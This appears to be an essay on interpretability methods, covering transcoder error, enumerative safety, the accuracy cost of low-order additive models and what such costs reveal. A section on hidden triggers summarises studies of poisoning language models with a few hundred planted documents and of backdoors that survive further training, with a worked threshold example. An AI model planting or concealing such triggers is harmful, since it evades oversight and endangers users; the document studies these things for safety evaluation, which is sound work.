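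To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing error back in at each layer, so that the corrected model's output exactly matches the original's. The graph then contains error nodes, which affect later features but are themselves unexplained. The corrected model can still work differently inside. When the researchers changed a feature, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions in the two models, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over further layers. The sizes of the effects were less accurate than their directions, and larger dictionaries made this worse, so listing more features would not obviously help.

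Fewer stages would leave less room for errors to grow. In a puzzle that asks which country goes with Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features at the first layer. But in the layer-by-layer version, the features for Copenhagen and Denmark also strengthen each other from layer to layer, and the shorter graph can't show this even if the original network does it too.

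Braun and colleagues tested their list more severely. For each input, their method predicts which subcomponents the model doesn't need. If the prediction is right, switching off any combination of these, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. Switching them all off together isn't a sufficient test, because two subcomponents may cancel each other, and removing only one would then change the output a lot. A typical position has nearly 9,800 unneeded subcomponents, which can be switched on and off in about 10²⁹⁴⁰ ways, so the researchers used an algorithm to search for the most damaging combinations.

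After 20 steps of this search, the model's predictions differed from the original ones by 0.83 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions, where 0 means identical. After 160 steps the difference was 25, and the output bore little relation to the original. Braun and colleagues argue that a good description need not survive every such attack, and they may be right, since the search can produce networks that would never occur in use. But a safety argument that assumes the unneeded pieces are irrelevant in every combination can't rely on this list yet.

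### Is a complete account realistic?

Nobody can examine every possible activation, so researchers make the problem smaller by splitting activations into features. Olah anticipated that there might still be too many features to read, and hopes to simplify the problem again by finding some organisation among them. Image networks contain families of features that do the same thing at different angles, sizes or colours, and the weights between them often follow the same pattern. Some language models seem to have neurons for "word X in language Y". With 50,000 words and 100 languages, such a family could have five million members, but a reviewer might only need to understand one rule with two variables.

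This is like going back from nine latents to six in the coloured shapes example. The order rises from one to two, because the rule combines a word with a language, but a reviewer has far less to read. This helps only if the rule has no important exceptions. Ameisen and colleagues mention features like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles", where more specific features cover the excluded cases. A reviewer who checked the general rule and skipped the members would miss a harmful exception. Still, testing a rule automatically on millions of members is much easier than interpreting each one.

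Some of a network's behavior may not correspond to any feature. A chess program may prefer a move because it has searched thousands of continuations, without any part of it representing the reason. Some units, such as a counter of how often a procedure has run, make sense only to someone who already understands the procedure. Both cases are a problem for a list of features that reviewers are supposed to understand one at a time. A list of weights may work better, because the network uses its weights for everything it computes.

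The Google DeepMind team that gave up on complete understanding lists the obstacles to it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The reconstruction error of feature dictionaries shows no sign of disappearing, and networks often repair themselves when researchers remove a part, which makes it hard to find out what the part did. Models also increasingly work over many steps and use outside tools. A layered count for a single token doesn't cover this, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. The team regards work toward that goal as one bet among several and does not call for it to stop. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

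*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* cites recent progress in response. In 2022, researchers described the circuit a model uses to pick out the right name in a sentence. It had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and their explanation left out the MLP layers. In models with sparse weights, circuits for behaviours of similar difficulty now consist of about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one in a day. However, the essay also reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that its author can think of.

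A comment on the essay raises the objection that seems to me hardest to answer. To be sure of any claim about a network, one has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would make the claim false, which requires knowing about the whole network. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant who is otherwise fairly optimistic about the field doubts that enumerative safety can work, because it would probably have to explain something like 99.9% of what a model does.

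Narrower claims are more realistic. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model adds two numbers below 100. They restricted the analysis to the 2,931 features prominent in such sums and could interpret most of the connections. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed into a feature for numbers that end in 5. But there are only 10,000 such sums, so one could check whether the model gets them right by running them all.

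Refusals are a more useful case, because nobody can test a model on every harmful request. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for "harmful requests" receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. A reviewer could check those inputs for missing kinds of harm. Any gap would be a lead to test with real prompts, even if the list of features is incomplete. A harmful request may still get through in some way that the features don't capture, even if the reviewer finds no gaps.

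## What does a small loss of accuracy mean once the representation is named?

Accuracy cost depends on both the interaction order and the representation, so a cost of "two points" means little until we know both. Let A* be the best accuracy that any model can reach on a task. Let A(k, e) be the best accuracy of a model that first applies the encoder e and then has order at most k in the units that e produces. Then

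cost(k, e) = A* − A(k, e)

Raising k can't increase the loss of accuracy, because a function of order two also has order at most three. Merging units into larger groups can't increase it either, because grouping never raises a function's order. Either change can therefore make the loss small, but only raising k gives us information about order. For the score built from four block parities, an order-three model in bits explains none of the variation, while an order-one model in blocks is exact.

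### One model, two descriptions

In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) modified a ResNet-50 to classify birds by adding up scores from separate parts of the photograph. The parts were either patches 16 pixels wide or square blocks of such patches.

| Block | Colour values per block | Highest possible order in 16-pixel patches | Species accuracy | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 patch | 768 | 1 | 33.2% | 31.8 |
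| 2 × 2 patches | 3,072 | 4 | 45.8% | 19.2 |
| 3 × 3 patches | 6,912 | 9 | 46.8% | 18.2 |
| No restriction | whole image | no limit | 65.0% | 0 |

We can describe the model in the second row as having order up to four in 16-pixel patches, or as an additive model in 32-pixel blocks. Both descriptions are correct, and the accuracy loss is 19.2 points under either. The loss fell from 31.8 points because the order rose, under the first description, or because the units grew while the order stayed at one, under the second. A paper that reported only "an additive model with an accuracy loss of 19 points" would omit that up to 3,072 colour values can interact inside each block.

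Going from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3 patches more than doubles the size of the units but gains only one point of accuracy. Enouen and Liu conclude that closing the remaining 18-point gap requires longer-range or higher-order interactions, though they allow that a better additive architecture might close part of it.

### Three baselines

Nobody knows A*, so researchers use the accuracy of a trained model instead. That model can be an end-to-end network that learns from the raw inputs without restriction, a black box that takes the same units as input as the restricted model but can combine them freely, or the deployed network whose safety is in question.

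The first two baselines divide the cost into two parts:

total cost = (end-to-end accuracy − black-box accuracy on the units) + (black-box accuracy on the units − restricted accuracy)

The first part of the loss comes from the encoder describing the input in these units, and the second comes from limiting the order. In the bird experiments, the end-to-end network of Koh and colleagues scored 82.5%, a network reading the 278 attributes scored 76.8%, and the order-two SPAM head scored 77.9%. The total loss of 4.6 points divides roughly into 5.7 points from using the attributes and about −1 from limiting the order.

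The second part is negative because the unrestricted network learned less than it could have. A weak baseline can also hide a real loss of accuracy. In their 2022 work on additive networks, Enouen and Liu measured errors of 0.387 for an additive model and 0.374 for an ordinary neural network on a dataset of hourly bicycle hire. Interactions seemed to reduce the error by about 3%. But a model with selected pairs had an error of only 0.127, so the ordinary network had evidently failed to learn something important. Hour and working day form a pair term because people hire bicycles at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days, and all afternoon on other days.

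When Enouen and Liu returned to the same data in 2025, their network left 6.6% of the variance unexplained and their additive model left 17.4%, so restricting the model to order one now added almost 11 percentage points of unexplained variance.

Even for the birds, the size of the loss depends on the baseline. The ResNet-50 in the table reached only 65.0%, perhaps partly because its training included masked images. If the baseline were the 82.5% that Koh and colleagues reported, the loss from using single patches would be 49 points instead of 32.

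### What the task needs and what the network does

When researchers train a restricted model from scratch and it does well, they have shown that the task can be done with few interactions. The deployed network may still use many, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

Suppose each input has three values, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each +1 or −1, and x₁ = x₂x₃ throughout the data. The correct label is x₁. A deployed network that computes x₂x₃ is always right on this data, and so is an additive model that reads x₁. The additive model therefore loses no accuracy, although it has order one and the network has order two. Comparing their outputs on the data doesn't reveal this difference either, because they agree on every example. They differ on inputs outside the data, such as (1, 1, −1), where the additive model returns 1 and the network returns −1. If all eight combinations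 of values were equally likely, no additive model could explain any of the network's variance.

Accuracy limits how often two classifiers can disagree. They agree whenever both are right, so the share of inputs on which they disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. It is at least the difference between their accuracies. Two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time could disagree on as many as 40% of inputs, or on none. If each is right 99% of the time, they can disagree on at most 2%, though this limit holds only for inputs like those in the test.

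A large loss of accuracy is more informative about the network than a small one. If the deployed network had order at most k in the chosen units, it would be one of the models that the restriction allows, so the best restricted model would be at least as accurate. If the best restricted model is less accurate, the network must therefore have order greater than k. However, researchers only have the restricted model that they managed to train, which may not be the best one.

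Enouen and Liu suggest trusting explanations that give each input a single score if an additive model can match the black box's accuracy or reproduce its predictions. Reproducing the predictions is evidence about the black box, while matching its accuracy is evidence about the task. As the example with three values shows, an additive model can match the black box's accuracy without reproducing its predictions.

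In hospital data, too, models with similar accuracy differed in how well a nearly additive formula approximated them. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained four kinds of model on records from a large stroke trial. The models were almost equally good at ranking patients by risk, scoring 0.789 to 0.794 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then approximated each model with a formula of 42 terms, only two of them interactions. The formula explained 98.8% of the variance in the logistic regressions' outputs but 92.5% for the neural networks. For the networks, it was off by an average of 0.30 in log-odds, which changes the odds by about a third.

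A simple model can predict outcomes as well as a network does without closely describing the network. Interactions don't account for all of the missing 7.5%, because the formula's curves may not be flexible enough and the averages include copies of the models with deliberately planted flaws.

Conversely, *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that simple approximations can closely match a network's outputs yet miss the accuracy the network gains over simpler models. Some of these approximations predicted outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

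A claim about the deployed network therefore needs its own measurement. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines the disagreement between a network f and an approximation g as

D = average of (g(x) − f(x))² over a stated distribution of inputs

and notes that this need not be the distribution used to fit g. For a safety argument, even a small average is weaker than one would like. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes approximations that fit a model on sampled data from those that equal it on every input. For example, there is a method that turns a whole forest of decision trees into one tree with identical outputs. An exact copy is the same function, however, so it also has the same interaction order.

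### Patches, concepts and columns compared

The table applies these distinctions to the main results so far. The bicycle row gives the difference in unexplained variance, and the others give differences in accuracy.

| Units | Encoder | Order | Baseline | Cost in points | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17-pixel patches, ImageNet | Deep network on each patch | 1 | End-to-end ResNet-50 | 19.6 | Separate patches are enough to label over half the photographs | That few pixels interact |
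| 278 bird attributes | ResNet-50 on the whole image | 2 | Network on the same attributes | about −1 | Pairs are enough once the attributes are given | Anything about interactions among pixels |
| 2,048 activations before the last layer | All of ResNet-50 except its last layer | 1 | The same network | 0 | The last layer is linear | That the network uses few interactions |
| 54 columns, forest cover | None | 2 | Network on the same columns | 19.2 | This order-two model is too limited | How many columns must interact |
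| 13 columns, bicycle hire | None | 3 | Network on the same columns | −0.4 | Groups of three columns are enough for the task | That the network has order three |

Only the activations row compares a model with itself, and in that row the restriction removes nothing. The other rows are about tasks. The evidence about existing image networks comes from Brendel and Bethge's masking test.

### Why accuracy can miss a trigger

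Average accuracy is a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose a network misbehaves only when a certain trigger appears, and the trigger appears in one input in 100,000. Removing the interaction that implements this behaviour changes the output only on those inputs, so accuracy can change by at most 0.001 percentage points, and it may well improve.

An ordinary test would almost certainly miss this. A test set of 10,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no trigger. For a model that is right 90% of the time, random variation in the measured accuracy would be about 0.3 percentage points, or 300 times the trigger's effect. The average squared disagreement D is no more sensitive, because a trigger that moves a probability from 0 to 1 adds only 0.00001 to it.

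The trigger's rate in the test data is also weak evidence of its rate in use, because someone who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt.

Typical evaluations can fail to detect such behaviour when it depends on a hidden trigger, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few hundred planted documents. With 250 of these, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, all the models learned to write gibberish after a trigger but wrote coherently without it. They did not test whether the behaviour would survive the further training that turns a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) included such training. Afterwards, the hidden behaviour never appeared on one set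 of ordinary prompts, and the models were as capable as unpoisoned models.

For this reason, studies of triggers usually report two rates. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) defines clean accuracy as the share of correct answers without the trigger, which was about 0.88 for its models. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model misbehaves, and it is close to 1 when a trigger works. A study of accuracy loss normally measures only something like clean accuracy.

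Restricting the order may not stop a model from responding to the trigger. If the whole trigger fits inside one unit, such as a three-word phrase or an image patch, a model of order one can still respond to it perfectly.

Even a trigger spread over several units can survive if the model makes a decision by comparing a sum with a threshold. Suppose that the log-odds of a harmful reply start at −10 and that each of three words adds 4:

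| Trigger words present | Log-odds | Probability of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.005% |
| 1 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |

The log-odds have order one in words, even though a harmful reply is likely only when all three words are present. A reviewer who read the list of weights could notice the oddly large weights on three harmless words, but could not learn about them from the loss of accuracy alone.

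### When the cost is informative

These problems are much smaller when the units are small, fixed in advance and readable, like the columns of many tables. No encoder can then hide interactions, so a small loss of accuracy means that the task needs few of them.

For tables, the loss of accuracy is often small. In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), a systematic review of published comparisons on real data, additive models remained competitive, especially on smaller datasets. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an order-two model on 300 datasets, where it ranked 11th of 29 models on tasks that predict a number and 7th of 32 on classification. Single-column terms alone did worse on every dataset they tried, and adding triples brought no significant improvement in early experiments.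 These ranks don't measure how much accuracy is lost, since the model in 11th place may be close to the first or far behind.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested their model on shifted data by cutting a connected region out of each dataset, training on the rest and testing on the removed region. On 18 of 22 datasets, the order-two model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading method based on decision trees. The average advantage was 0.25 in R², but two datasets accounted for more than half of it, and the median was 0.12. The order-two model also uses smooth curves where LightGBM uses steps, so smoothness may explain the result better than low order does.

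With readable columns, one can replace the average with a worst case. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare a model f with a reference model f₀ that experts already trust, and look for the largest deviation:

maximum of D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

Here D measures the difference between two outputs, and C contains every input the model might conceivably receive, including improbable ones such as a body temperature of 27 °C. How often an input occurs no longer matters. If f is additive and f₀ is constant, C can be searched one column at a time. For 25 columns of 100 possible values each, this takes 2,500 evaluations, compared with 10⁵⁰ for all combinations. Wei and colleagues add that a large deviation is a reason to investigate but not necessarily a danger.

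Small units also help in auditing black boxes. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of their stroke models, and the language model GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the copies, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. In eight of the copies, the flaw was a risk set too low for patients with a particular combination of two or three conditions, and GPT-6 Astra found it in every run. It could test combinations on invented patients, so it didn't need examples from the data, and 25 columns give only 300 pairs and 2,300 triples to try. But these flaws were large, affected 6% to 13% of patients and belonged to types that the prompt described. Also, more than half of the checkable problems that GPT-6 Astra reported failed a check against the model.

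A model's terms can be hard to read even when its input columns are readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms of popular order-two models often have such irregular contours that nobody can check them against expert knowledge. Koike therefore restricts every pair term to a simple bump shape. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as standard order-two models.

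A large loss of accuracy, measured in fixed units, shows that interactions matter, provided that the researchers trained the restricted model well. On two large datasets, one on particle physics and one on the release years of songs, even the order-five model of Enouen and Liu was less accurate than a neural network. They infer that the data contain important interactions among more than five columns. But in the same comparison, an order-two model of a different design beat their order-five model on both datasets. On the physics data it scored 0.811, compared with 0.802 for their model and 0.823 for the network. At least part of the gap was therefore due to how they built or trained their model. The remaining gap may still reflect interactions among larger groups of columns, but we can't determine from these results how large those groups are.

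### What a paper should report

A paper that reports an accuracy cost should give enough detail for readers to tell these cases apart:

- the units, and whether someone chose them in advance or a network learned them
- the size of the encoder, ideally as the share of the model's parameters that come before the units
- the number of raw inputs that can affect one unit
- the order, the scale of the output on which it holds, and how the researchers selected the terms
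- the accuracy of an end-to-end network and of a black box that reads the same units
- for any claim about a deployed network, how closely the restricted model reproduces that network's outputs, and on which inputs
- the same results on shifted data

The most useful shifted data would separate units that usually occur together. In the example with three values, a single input on which x₁ and x₂x₃ differ distinguishes the two models. For the bird models, researchers could combine the head of one species with the wings of another and check whether the "striped wing" score follows the head or the wings.
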